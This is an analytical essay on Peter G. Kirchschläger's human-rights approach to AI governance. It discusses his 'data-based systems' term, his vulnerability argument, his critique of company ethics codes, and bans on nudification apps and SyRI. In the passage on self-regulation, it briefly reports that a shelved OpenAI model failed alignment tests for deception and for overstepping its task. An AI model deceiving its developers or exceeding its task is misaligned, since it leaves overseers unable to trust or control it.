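# Peter G. Kirchschläger's human-rights-based approach to governing data-based systems

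## What Kirchschläger proposes and why he speaks of "data-based systems"

Peter G. Kirchschläger (born in Vienna in 1977; spelled Kirchschlaeger in his English publications) is professor of theological ethics at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, where he directs the Institute of Social Ethics. He argues that human rights should be the legally binding basis for regulating artificial intelligence worldwide, and that governments should not leave regulation to technology companies. He rejects the phrase "artificial intelligence" and writes "data-based systems" (DS) instead.

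Kirchschläger makes two proposals. First, states should agree on global rules that require respect for human rights at every stage of a system's life, from the mining of its raw materials to the decision whether to use it at all. He calls systems that meet this standard human-rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS). Second, the United Nations should set up an International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) to examine systems before they go on sale, much as regulators examine medicines, and keep those that violate human rights off the market. In the interview *Peter G. Kirchschläger* (2026), he told Renate Kromp that human rights and environmental standards are only the "absolute minimum" of ethics, which also includes things like mercy, honesty and courage.

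Kirchschläger worked on human rights before he turned to AI. According to the University of Lucerne's biography, *Prof. Dr. theol. lic. phil. Peter G. Kirchschläger*, he studied theology, philosophy and political science, sat on the board of the Swiss Centre of Expertise in Human Rights from 2011 to 2015, took up his chair at Lucerne in 2017 and has been a visiting professor at ETH Zurich since 2023. In 2013 he published a German book on how to justify human rights to both religious and secular readers. He had therefore already developed his moral theory when he wrote *Digital Transformation and Ethics* (2021), a 537-page book that applies it to health care, finance, weapons and self-driving cars, among other fields. The review by Das (2021), *Digital Transformation and Ethics in the Context of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, mostly summarises the chapters, and its only criticism is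 that the book has no index. Kirchschläger's articles from 2024 to 2026 make the same case more briefly. On 30 November 2026 he launched another book, *Ethik der «KI»*, in which he introduces the word "Dominismus". The University of Lucerne's report on the launch, *«Wir sind ‹KI› nicht einmal egal!»*, explains this as his name for a few multinational companies' capture of technological progress for profit and power.

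### Who owes what under human rights law

In law, human rights are claims that individuals hold against states. The UN General Assembly listed them in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. Two treaties adopted in 1966 and in force since 1976 made most of these rights binding, each only on the states that ratify it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, free expression and fair trial, among other things. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and a share in the benefits of scientific progress. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, which matters here because Kirchschläger's complaint is mainly about companies from those two countries.

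Lawyers commonly divide a state's human rights obligations into three duties. The state must respect rights, so its police may not read private messages at will. It must protect people's rights against others, so it has to stop a company from selling those messages. And it must fulfil rights, which means providing courts, schools and clinics. Human rights apply to companies indirectly, through the duty to protect. A state that tolerates a company's harvesting of personal data may be in breach of that duty, but the company is not a party to either covenant and is accountable only under whatever national law the state has passed.

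The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, keep this arrangement and add an expectation of companies. States have a *duty* to protect human rights, while companies have a *responsibility* to respect them: they should avoid infringing rights, check their own operations and business relationships for harm, and help to repair the harm they cause. Victims should have access to a remedy. The difference in wording is deliberate, since the Principles are not a treaty and a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a state has written the requirement into a statute. So when Kirchschläger accuses companies of violating human rights, he is always making a moral charge but only sometimes a legal one. Much of his proposal is meant to make companies' moral responsibilities legally binding.

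Recent diplomacy has not closed this gap. In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"* (2025), Kirchschläger examines a Human Rights Council resolution of July 2023, a General Assembly resolution of March 2024 and the Pact for the Future of September 2024. He concludes that none of these UN texts enables anyone to stop a rights-violating practice, requires technology companies to change anything, or allows anyone to hold companies or states to account. The Council of Europe went further in 2024 and adopted what *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society* describes as the first legally binding international convention on AI, though neither that convention nor the EU's AI Act gives individuals any new rights. The subject is at least getting more attention. According to a Swiss notice that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *The impact of AI on human rights*, the Human Rights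 Council session ending in October 2026 focused on it.

### The quarrel with the word "intelligence"

Kirchschläger makes his most recent scholarly case for the term "data-based systems" in *Steps Towards "Responsible" and Human-Centered "AI"* (2026). He starts from a definition of AI as the attempt to imitate or fulfil cognitive functions of human thought by technical means. He accepts the word "artificial", since people make the technology, but has two objections to "intelligence". The first, which he takes from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, is that intelligence lies partly in how someone goes about a task, so a correct solution is not enough to show intelligence. The second is that machines cover only certain areas of intelligence. They can simulate emotion and personal relationships, and more computing power will improve the simulation, but he holds that the simulation will never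 become emotional or social intelligence.

Kirchschläger's own term, "data-based systems", describes what the systems do. They generate, collect and evaluate data, and on that basis they perceive (through sensors or language), predict and decide. He wants the term to draw attention to their dependence on data and the faults he thinks follow from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics* (2024) lists several: nobody can trace how a result was reached, biased data lead to discriminatory decisions, and a system easily mistakes a correlation for a cause. For example, children both eat more ice cream and have more road accidents in a summer month, but the ice cream doesn't cause the accidents. Children are out more during the holidays.

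He also has a practical reason for avoiding the word "intelligence". In *Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre ethische Dimension* (2024), he writes that it raises expectations the technology cannot meet and makes people trust the technology too much, so that they hand over tasks that ought to stay with humans. This is probably his best argument for the new term, because it concerns what people do and does not depend on settling what intelligence is. Researchers could test it by giving people the same system under two names, but he offers no such evidence.

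The term "data-based systems" has not spread widely. In Kromp's interview, the magazine expands DS as "Digitale Systeme" (digital systems), which omits "data-based", the word Kirchschläger's argument depends on.

### Why he holds humans alone responsible

Kirchschläger denies that data-based systems have moral capability or intelligence. The first denial matters more in his thinking, and he argues for it with the same two examples in almost every text.

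Engineers could train a care robot to cry when its patient cries. It would do so perfectly, and nobody would think that it felt anything. They could also train it to slap the patient, and it would do that just as perfectly. A human nurse ordered to do this would be free to refuse, and therefore responsible for refusing.

The second example is a self-driving car that sets its own rules. It might adopt the rule of getting from A to B as fast as possible, regardless of who is in the way. Kirchschläger argues that a human driver can see that this rule is efficient but wrong, while the car cannot. He draws on Immanuel Kant's test that a moral rule must be one we could want as a universal law. According to his 2025 article, it must be conceivable that all humans, as free and equal persons, would agree to the reasons behind the rule. When he denies that machines have autonomy, he means that they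 can generate rules but cannot judge them in this way.

He adds vulnerability, conscience, freedom and responsibility to autonomy as things that human morality needs and machines lack. His 2024 article on the complexity of ethics explains how some of these are connected. Conscience applies a general moral demand to a particular encounter with particular people. Freedom is the ability to choose for or against the good, including the ability to want what one would rather not do. Machines have no freedom because others make them; even a self-learning system starts, as he puts it figuratively, from a first line of code that a human wrote. Responsibility requires freedom, so machines cannot bear it either.

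Kirchschläger grants in *Ethische KI?* (2022) that developers can train a system to follow rules against lying or stealing, and that systems can help people with moral decisions. But a system would follow unethical rules just as reliably, and it would be unable to decide what to do when rules conflict or when acting humanely means breaking one.

Kirchschläger concludes that only humans are responsible for what the systems do. In the German article of 2024, he writes that it makes no sense to punish a self-driving car for an accident by cutting its power or scrapping it. He told the Catholic news agency Kathpress in *Ethiker Kirchschläger* (2026) that one has to look for the people, companies and institutions behind the systems, and warned against placing the whole burden on individual users.

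### "Dumber and dumber"

Kirchschläger's claim in the 2025 article that AI "is getting dumber and dumber" is plainly wrong. His reason is that AI training data increasingly include text that generative systems produced. He had made the same claim in German a year earlier.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which is silver-medal level. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Scores have also risen on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched its hardest tier in July 2025,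 the best system scored about 5%, and later models have scored far higher.

Kirchschläger describes a real mechanism, since a model that learns from its own unfiltered output can get worse. But developers can filter that output, and in mathematics and programming they can keep only what passes an independent check, which would reject a bad proof.

His own article is hard to reconcile with the claim, since a few pages later he lists logical deduction among the areas where these systems already "massively outperform humans". The "dumber and dumber" remark is absent from the 2026 article, where he writes instead that the systems are trained on and represent "the online past". That statement is more careful and largely fair about where the training data come from, but it is wrong about what the systems can produce, since the Olympiad sets new problems every year and the models had to work out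 the solutions themselves.

Kirchschläger could answer that none of this is intelligence, because intelligence depends on how one reaches a result and includes feeling and social understanding. If he defines the word that way, the Olympiad results don't count against his thesis. But the thesis is then only about the meaning of a word, and we could not use it to predict what the systems will be able to do next year. He also could not say that the systems are getting dumber, because that assumes they can be placed on a scale of intelligence.

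### What survives

The mathematical results do not weaken the argument about moral agency, because a system can find a proof without caring whether anyone gets hurt. The self-driving car with the ruthless rule was capable but had no grasp of why its rule was wrong, so greater capability makes that example more worrying.

Kirchschläger's arguments may not show that machines *cannot* be moral agents. The robot example shows that a robot trained on one response can behave as if it had a feeling it lacks. It does not show that no machine could ever have the feeling, which he asserts for "neither today nor tomorrow" without a separate argument. The argument from the first line of code is weaker still. Nobody chooses their genes or their upbringing, so an origin outside one's control cannot by itself rule out freedom. In a system that learns, the first line also determines rather little of the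 later behaviour, as Kirchschläger in effect concedes when he complains that the results are unpredictable and impossible to explain. He mentions only briefly some less demanding views of moral agency, the "functional morality" of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen and the "mindless morality" that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend for agents without free will or mental states. Someone who accepts such a view can still say that humans should answer for the damage machines cause.

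Kirchschläger's principle that humans are responsible matters most for regulation. Lawmakers and courts don't have to settle metaphysical questions before assigning liability. Courts hold corporations liable, for example, even though corporations have no conscience. A legislature can make manufacturers and operators answer for their systems simply because they built them, profit from them and can change them. Under Kirchschläger's principle, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that the machine decided. But the principle does not settle how to divide liability between the developer, the company that deploys the system and the state that allowed it, and it is of little use to an injured person until someone settles that.

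The case for regulation does not need the new vocabulary either. The EU's AI Act governs "AI systems", but its definition uses the phrase "machine-based system" and never mentions intelligence. The same phrase appears among the key technical concepts in the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his favourite comparison, Kirchschläger told Kromp that everything from yoghurt to pharmaceuticals has to pass some approval before it reaches the market, while data-based systems do not. This comparison does not depend on the vocabulary, because regulators examine a drug for its effects on people. Similarly, an app that turns photographs of children into sexual images, the case he cites most often, violates the children's rights however intelligent the software is.

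## Why human rights and not company ethics codes

### What the standard covers

Kirchschläger's 2025 article defines human-rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS) by the requirement that people respect, protect, implement and realise human rights in a system's design, development, production, distribution and use, and in its non-use where there are human rights concerns. "Respect" and "protect" match two of the state's legal duties, and "implement" and "realise" roughly cover a third, the duty to fulfil rights. Taken literally, the definition requires more than harmless products and goes beyond the UN Guiding Principles, which expect companies only to respect rights. Kirchschläger does not say who is responsible for protecting, implementing and realising them.

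He names the stages without writing a test for each. But his texts contain enough examples to show what each stage might involve:

| Stage | What the standard would ask, using his examples |
|---|---|
| Design | A company does not plan an app that sexualises pictures of children |
| Development | Engineers do not build on personal data that someone took without permission |
| Production | Manufacturers limit the damage done by mining raw materials and generating power |
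| Distribution | Nobody puts a rights-violating product on sale |
| Use | Operators do not exploit what they know about people to steer their purchases or votes |
| Non-use | Armies do without weapons that cannot tell combatants from civilians |

Kirchschläger's approach includes the option of not using a technology, which is unusual because most rules for a technology cover how to use it. In his 2022 article, he describes non-use as an ethically justified renunciation and extends it to systems that destroy the environment.

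The definition does not include a way to measure compliance. Kirchschläger praises systems that classify tumours more precisely than before. If one of them were slightly less accurate for one ethnic group than for another, the right to equal treatment would clearly be relevant, but a hospital could not determine from HRBDS how large a gap would violate it.

### The argument for human rights

Kirchschläger does not number his premises, but put together from several texts his argument runs like this:

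1. Rules restrict people's freedom, so they need a justification that every person could accept.
2. The principle of vulnerability gives human rights such a justification.
3. The resulting rights are a minimum, so they do not overburden technology.
4. They belong to no single culture, and they protect the diversity of cultures.
5. Human rights should therefore be the basis of binding global rules for data-based systems.

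The first premise applies to human rights themselves. Kirchschläger argues in *How can we justify human rights?* (2016) that if we take people's autonomy seriously, we owe them a reason why human rights should restrict their freedom. He considers a reason good if all people could agree to it as free and equal persons. This test is a thought experiment, and he explicitly does not mean a worldwide referendum, so a rule can pass even if many people reject it.

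This premise does not exclude company ethics codes. The test depends on the reasons for a rule, not on who wrote it, so a company's privacy rule could pass as easily as a treaty. Kirchschläger's objection to codes comes instead from the vulnerability argument.

### From vulnerability to rights

*Verletzbarkeit und Menschenrechte* (2023) ("Vulnerability and human rights") gives the fullest version of that argument. Kirchschläger uses "vulnerability" to mean that others can attack or injure us and that we can't fully protect ourselves. He holds that everyone is vulnerable, citing Thomas Hobbes's observation that even the strongest person has something to fear from the weakest, who can plot or find allies. Vulnerability on its own is a fact with no moral quality, so he argues step by step for the *principle* of vulnerability, which is a moral claim.

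A healthy person knows that she could fall ill tomorrow, and she wants to do something about it. In recognising her vulnerability, she also recognises that she is the subject of her own life, someone who acts and suffers and can take a stance towards herself. Kirchschläger calls these the "first-person perspective" and the "self-relation", and he holds that nobody can live as a human being without them. Injury can damage them too. She then realises that all other people are also vulnerable and the subjects of their own lives. Because nobody knows whether or when their vulnerability will turn into injury, she is willing to grant rights to herself and everyone else, as the most reasonable and advantageous solution for her. The law must be able to enforce these rights, because otherwise she could not rely on them.

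Not every injury calls for a human right. Kirchschläger starts from historical experiences of injustice and selects among them by eight criteria:

- fundamentality: people need the protected good to survive or to live as human beings;
- universality: there are rational grounds for protecting it for everyone, everywhere and always;
- inalienability: nobody can acquire or lose the right;
- justiciability: a legal system can enforce it;
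- multidimensionality: it makes sense in legal, political, moral and historical terms;
- categorical character: people hold it without meeting any condition;
- equality: everyone can enjoy it without distinction;
- individual validity: a person holds it independently of any group.

The list of rights stays open, because new threats may reveal new kinds of injury.

Two of these criteria explain why a company ethics code cannot replace human rights, even if its content is excellent. The protection is not inalienable, because the company can withdraw its promise, and users normally cannot enforce the code in court.

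### Does my vulnerability give me a reason to protect you?

The argument is weakest at the step from self-interest to rights for everyone. Someone who knows that she can be harmed has a reason to want protection, and to make a deal with people whose help she needs or whose attacks she fears. It is much less clear why she should include people who can neither help nor harm her. This is a well-known problem for theories that base justice on mutual advantage, and it is especially awkward for Kirchschläger because he wants HRBDS to protect the powerless from the powerful.

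Kirchschläger answers two objections. The first is that people who do not fear injury, perhaps for religious reasons, might see no advantage in human rights. He replies that their freedom to hold such beliefs is itself vulnerable. The second is that keeping one's side of the bargain might not be prudent if nobody enforced it. He replies that equal rights remain the best solution because we cannot predict our own injuries.

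Uncertainty about their own future gives people only a limited reason to protect others. The American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know who they were, rich or poor, strong or weak. Behind this "veil of ignorance", self-interest leads people to look after the worst off. The people in Kirchschläger's argument know who they are, so the head of a technology company may well fall ill but need not worry about becoming a child miner.

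In places, Kirchschläger relies on consistency instead, arguing that a person aware of her own vulnerability grants rights to all because all are equally vulnerable. Consistency obliges her to admit that others have as good a reason to want protection as she has, but this does not give her a reason to provide it. That step needs the moral premise that everyone counts equally, which is already part of the test of what free and equal persons could agree to. The argument works better if that test supplies the moral premise and vulnerability is used only to identify what such people would want to protect, although vulnerability then does not justify human rights by itself.

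Kirchschläger's approach also raises a question about who holds the rights. He writes that people have human rights because they become aware of their vulnerability and what it means, not simply because they are vulnerable. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia have no such awareness. He would reply that the moral community grants rights to all humans, including them, but then their rights depend on a decision by others. Bilgen (2026) avoids this problem in *Subjects Out of Compassion* by basing legal subjecthood on vulnerability and compassion, so that it covers humans without autonomy as well as animals and nature. Bilgen is criticizing the Kantian focus on autonomy in general, not Kirchschläger.

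Legislators need not worry much about this, because states that have ratified the human rights covenants must honour them whichever derivation of human rights is best. But it weakens Kirchschläger's claim that human rights have an ethical justification no other set of values can match.

### A minimum that belongs to no culture

Kirchschläger wrote in 2025 that human rights guarantee only physical survival and a life in dignity. A more demanding ethic might stifle technology, but he thinks this minimum will not, and he even expects it to encourage innovation. However, a minimal set of rights can still be expensive to comply with. HRBDS applies these rights to the whole value chain, and a company that had to show that nobody violated a worker's rights anywhere between the mine and the data centre would face a very large task, though he may be right that it is worth it.

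Kirchschläger claims that human rights are universal in that they are not anchored in any particular culture, tradition, religion or worldview. They protect freedom of belief and conscience, and so allow different cultures to live side by side. He accepts that colonial powers signed the Universal Declaration of 1948, but separates the justification of human rights from that document's history.

Kirchschläger's best illustration comes from his own country, Switzerland, where opponents of votes for women argued well into the twentieth century that exclusion was part of Swiss tradition, that it had served the country well and that outsiders should not interfere. Some warned that women's suffrage would bring Bolshevism to Switzerland. Kirchschläger points out that people all over the world use the same arguments when they want to deny someone's rights, so the arguments can't really rest on what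 is special about one culture. This is a good reply to governments that appeal to tradition to silence their own citizens, but a weaker one to people who accept human rights and rank them differently when they conflict.

### "Sermons", "locals" and "international players"

Kirchschläger sorts existing attempts to govern data-based systems into three generations. One, the "sermons", consists of declarations, principles and guidelines, which he complains "lack implementation during the working week". Another, the "locals", consists of national and regional laws, including the EU's AI Act and the Chinese and American rules. He thinks these laws are too narrow because the technology is global.

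The "international players" are two models for a world body. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments scientific findings but has no legal authority. The other is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel and audits compliance. Kirchschläger doubts that a model made for one self-contained industry would suit a technology used in all of them. The same doubt applies to the model he prefers, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

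For each generation, as for the UN texts, Kirchschläger asks whether anyone can use it to stop rights violations, whether it requires technology companies to change anything, and whether anyone can hold states or companies to account under it. He answers no to all three questions each time.

Kirchschläger is mostly right about the sermons, though few of them are company codes. His list includes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD principles, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the codes of engineering associations. These texts usually have more public authority than a code a company writes for itself, so if they fail his questions, a company code is unlikely to do better.

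The flat "no" is unfair to binding law. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a system from the EU market, and the fine for a prohibited practice can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used older law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of one's data. The authority stopped a practice and the company had to change it, which are the first two things Kirchschläger asks about.

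Kirchschläger could reply that the Italian order did nothing for anyone outside Italy. That is true, but if the answer to his questions is "no" whenever a law does not apply everywhere, only a world law could pass, and the questions just repeat his view that the rules must be global. There is a better case for saying that the AI Act, though binding, does too little. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, by Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that shares much of his outlook, objects that the Act leaves the most dangerous uses legal and exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements.

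The three questions are least suited to the international actors. Both models were only proposals for AI, so neither could stop anything. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but like the IPCC, it can only advise. The agency Kirchschläger proposes does not exist either, so the answer to all three questions would currently be no for it as well.

### What companies can do that treaties cannot

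In his 2026 article, Kirchschläger asks companies to accept full responsibility for their systems, bring ethics into research from the start and support binding global regulation. He rejects the idea that they can regulate themselves, though it has more merit than he allows.

Companies move faster than legislatures. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers then had to add rules for a kind of model that the draft had barely addressed. Companies also know their systems better, because their engineers see test results and failures that an outside regulator may learn of months later, if at all.

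Company codes can also supply detail. A right to privacy does not specify how long to keep a user's conversations or which employee has to check. Continental, the German car-parts maker, appoints "AI owners" who are responsible for carrying out its guidelines.

Some companies have also held back when doing so went against their commercial interests. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for that October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These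 internal tests found the problem sooner than enforcement of any treaty would have.

So self-regulation does sometimes work. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided otherwise. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception and overstepping a task, which only partly overlap with human rights concerns.

### What Google and Meta changed

Kirchschläger's main evidence against self-regulation is what two companies changed in early 2025. He is right about the direction of both changes, but he exaggerates them.

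Google revised its AI principles on 4 February 2025, though Kirchschläger writes that it removed them. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, the revision dropped Google's promises not to pursue weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2025), in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, explains that the new text still mentions human rights, but only as something Google will try to "align" with through due diligence. The center calls this reference almost meaningless. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post, according to Fortune (2025). The post names respect for human rights among the values that should guide AI, but does not mention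 the old promises.

Kirchschläger writes that Meta would stop its ethically informed moderation, including its fight against hate speech and incitement to violence. Meta did not stop moderating, but on 7 January 2025 it closed its American fact-checking network and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. CNN (2025) reported that Meta had dropped its ban on statements that a protected group does not or should not exist, and that users may now argue for keeping women or men out of certain military, police and teaching jobs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement, which is closer to Kirchschläger's account.

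The Meta case is also less clear-cut on human rights grounds. EFF (2025) at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes many mistakes, because posts by LGBTQ+ users had been among those wrongly censored. It objected once it learned of the new rules on hateful conduct. Freedom of expression is also a human right, so appealing to human rights does not determine how much a platform should delete.

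The two cases show how easily self-regulation can end, though they are too few to establish Kirchschläger's conclusion that it always fails. Google's pledges had affected a very large contract, but seven years after making them, the company dropped them without needing anyone's permission.

### What companies write down

Niklas Obermann, Daniel Lupp and Uta Wilkens published a broader survey in *Responsible and Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Güldenberg, Wilkens and Stoneham, 2026), the journal issue that also contains Kirchschläger's latest article. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they searched for AI guidelines from the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's leading share index. They analysed 95 documents against eight criteria, from explainability to the prevention of job losses.

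| Public AI guidelines | Companies (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Superficial, mostly about technical matters | 8 |
| Comprehensive, with steps for putting them into practice | 11 |

Only Deutsche Telekom covered all eight criteria in depth. Six of the 21 companies without public guidelines indicated that they had internal ones, so more guidelines may exist than the survey found. The material had hardly changed between the two searches, although the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Obermann and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is a starting point but cannot replace a full system of governance.

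The survey supports Kirchschläger only indirectly. Most DAX companies use AI more than they develop it, and they are not the American and Chinese firms he has in mind. The researchers also studied what companies published, which may differ from what they do. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill came closer to measuring behaviour in 2018, when they gave software-related dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made no significant difference to their decisions. The study was a questionnaire, and a company can back its code with audits and dismissals, but the result suggests that an ethics code alone changes little.

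### Who can enforce and who can revoke

Company codes and human rights often overlap in content. Access Now notes that many of the largest AI developers have committed to the UN Guiding Principles. In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 sets of AI principles from companies, governments and others, and found references to human rights in 64% of them. Kirchschläger's objection would apply even to a company code that copied the Universal Declaration word for word, because the company could delete the text and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

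The dispute is therefore largely about who can enforce a rule and who can revoke it. Law has the advantage on both points, though a smaller one than Kirchschläger suggests. Parliaments can repeal laws and governments can leave treaties, but they usually have to do so in public and by a set procedure.

Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna reached a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2020). They describe much of the industry's talk of ethics as "ethics washing", because the codes are vague and nobody enforces them. They propose instead to design systems around human rights in consultation with the people affected, test them before and after release, give an independent body legal powers to investigate and punish, and keep records so that others can check what a system did.

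They take human rights from existing law, so they do not need Kirchschläger's argument from vulnerability and avoid its weakest step. They also say more about testing and evidence, which a regulator would need in the tumour example. A single country could adopt their scheme without waiting for a new UN agency.

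## Banning systems that violate human rights

### No benefit can make up for a violation

Kirchschläger wants the law to keep data-based systems that violate human rights off the market. His 2025 article describes two mistakes that he thinks people often make about the technology. They weigh a system's dangers against its opportunities, as if enough good could cancel the bad, and they accept human rights violations because they expect great benefits. He considers every violation unacceptable, whatever the system's benefits or profits.

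Suppose a company trains a system to design new drugs, a use Kirchschläger praises, but takes patients' records without permission to train it. Under his rule, the company cannot justify this by the lives its drugs will save. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called rights of this kind "side constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good goal and that nobody may trade them against it.

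The rule is clear once we know that someone has violated a right, but it doesn't help us determine whether they have. Many countries let researchers use health records without each patient's consent if they remove the names and an ethics committee approves. Whether the drug company violated anyone's privacy depends on conditions like these. Legislators allow such research partly because it is useful, so the benefits that Kirchschläger rejects as an excuse for a violation already influence what counts as one.

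### Lensa and the "undressing" apps

Kirchschläger's standard example is Lensa, a photo app made by Prisma Labs. In late 2022 it began selling "magic avatars", stylised portraits generated from users' selfies. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, received 100 avatars, 16 of which showed her topless. The writer Olivia Snow uploaded photos from her childhood and got sexualised pictures back. Kirchschläger cites both women's reports. He writes that in 2025 a company could still sell an app that sexualises children's images, make a lot of money and face no consequences.

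This claim is nearly right about Lensa. Users sued its maker, Prisma Labs, in 2023, but over how the company handled their facial data, and a judge sent the case to private arbitration. For such companies in general, the claim was already out of date in 2025. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps for advertising them on its platforms. That October, Italy's data protection authority ordered the makers of Clothoff, another such app, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British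 and EU regulators opened investigations.

Most of these actions came after the harm. The EU has since banned the products themselves through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds "nudification" systems and systems that generate child sexual abuse material to the practices prohibited by the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make such material, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

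Lensa could only fall under the second condition, since Prisma Labs did not intend to undress anyone. Sixteen out of a hundred pictures were topless, a result that looks reproducible. But for images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, and many of Lensa's avatars looked like paintings or comics. Kirchschläger uses "sexualises" to cover more than the EU has prohibited.

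On the first day of enforcement, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October. The one site that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law. A single day is little evidence of whether a ban works, but Kirchschläger would expect a regional law to be hard to enforce against sites run from elsewhere.

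### Children on social media, and weapons

Kirchschläger writes that social media harm people's mental and physical health, especially that of children and adolescents. He lists this harm among ten global dangers and suggests "anti-social media" as a better name. The University of Lucerne's *Protecting the Rights of the Child in the Field of «AI»* (2025) announces his remedy, "Rights of the Child-Based Data-Based Systems", which applies the HRBDS standard to children's rights.

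Kirchschläger's 2025 article sets no minimum age for social media. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. This is a different kind of ban because it restricts children as well as companies. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, gives children a right to seek and receive information as well as a right to protection. A ban on particular features, such as feeds designed to keep children scrolling, would fit his approach better because it would change the product and leave children their access to information.

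Kirchschläger makes two arguments against automated weapons. The first is that they cannot tell combatants from civilians or apply the principle of proportionality, which in the law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. He bases this argument on work from 2008 and 2011, and it gets weaker as recognition systems improve. The second is that governments would start more wars if they expected fewer casualties and so less political damage, a worry that better technology strengthens.

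Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, likewise warns in *AI in conflict* (2026) of algorithmic profiling that turns target selection into an automated "factory of targets". But a ban on selling products hardly applies to an army that builds its own weapons, and the AI Act does not cover military systems.

### SyRI: how a court finds a violation

A Dutch case shows how much a ban on systems that violate human rights depends on what counts as a violation. From 2014, Dutch law authorised SyRI ("system risk indication"), a system used to look for people likely to be committing welfare fraud. Municipalities and national agencies could ask for an investigation of a neighbourhood. A government body then replaced names with codes, linked records on matters such as work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and ran them through a risk model. It restored the identities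 of those the model flagged, and the labour inspectorate examined them further before reporting them to the agencies. Nobody told these people that they had been flagged.

Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the state. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. That right is not absolute. A state may limit it if the limit passes the proportionality test, which has four parts:

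1. **Basis in law.** Parliament had passed a statute for SyRI. The court left open whether it was clear enough, because the system failed on other grounds.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The court accepted that fighting fraud protects a country's economic well-being and public trust in the welfare system.
3. **Necessity.** It also accepted that the state had weighty reasons to fight fraud and could use new technology to do so. A stricter court might have asked for results, since the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new fraud.
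4. **No excessive burden.** Here SyRI failed. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. The judges therefore could not check how it worked, and the people it flagged could not defend themselves. The state had used SyRI only in poorer "problem" neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk of discrimination that nobody could rule out without seeing the model.

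The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court had not prohibited linking data to find fraud, and a more open system with better safeguards might have passed its review.

Kirchschläger's rule would have added nothing to existing law in the SyRI case. The court considered the benefit of catching fraudsters before it found a violation. After that finding, the government could not keep SyRI by arguing that the savings were worth it, which is the same argument his rule forbids at that point.

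Kirchschläger needs the proportionality test, and with it some weighing of benefits. If he counted every interference with a right as a violation, a welfare office could not compare a claimant's stated income with tax records. The ban he favours most, on nudification systems, would also be a violation. The EU's legislators concede that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and they defend it as a proportionate limit on both.

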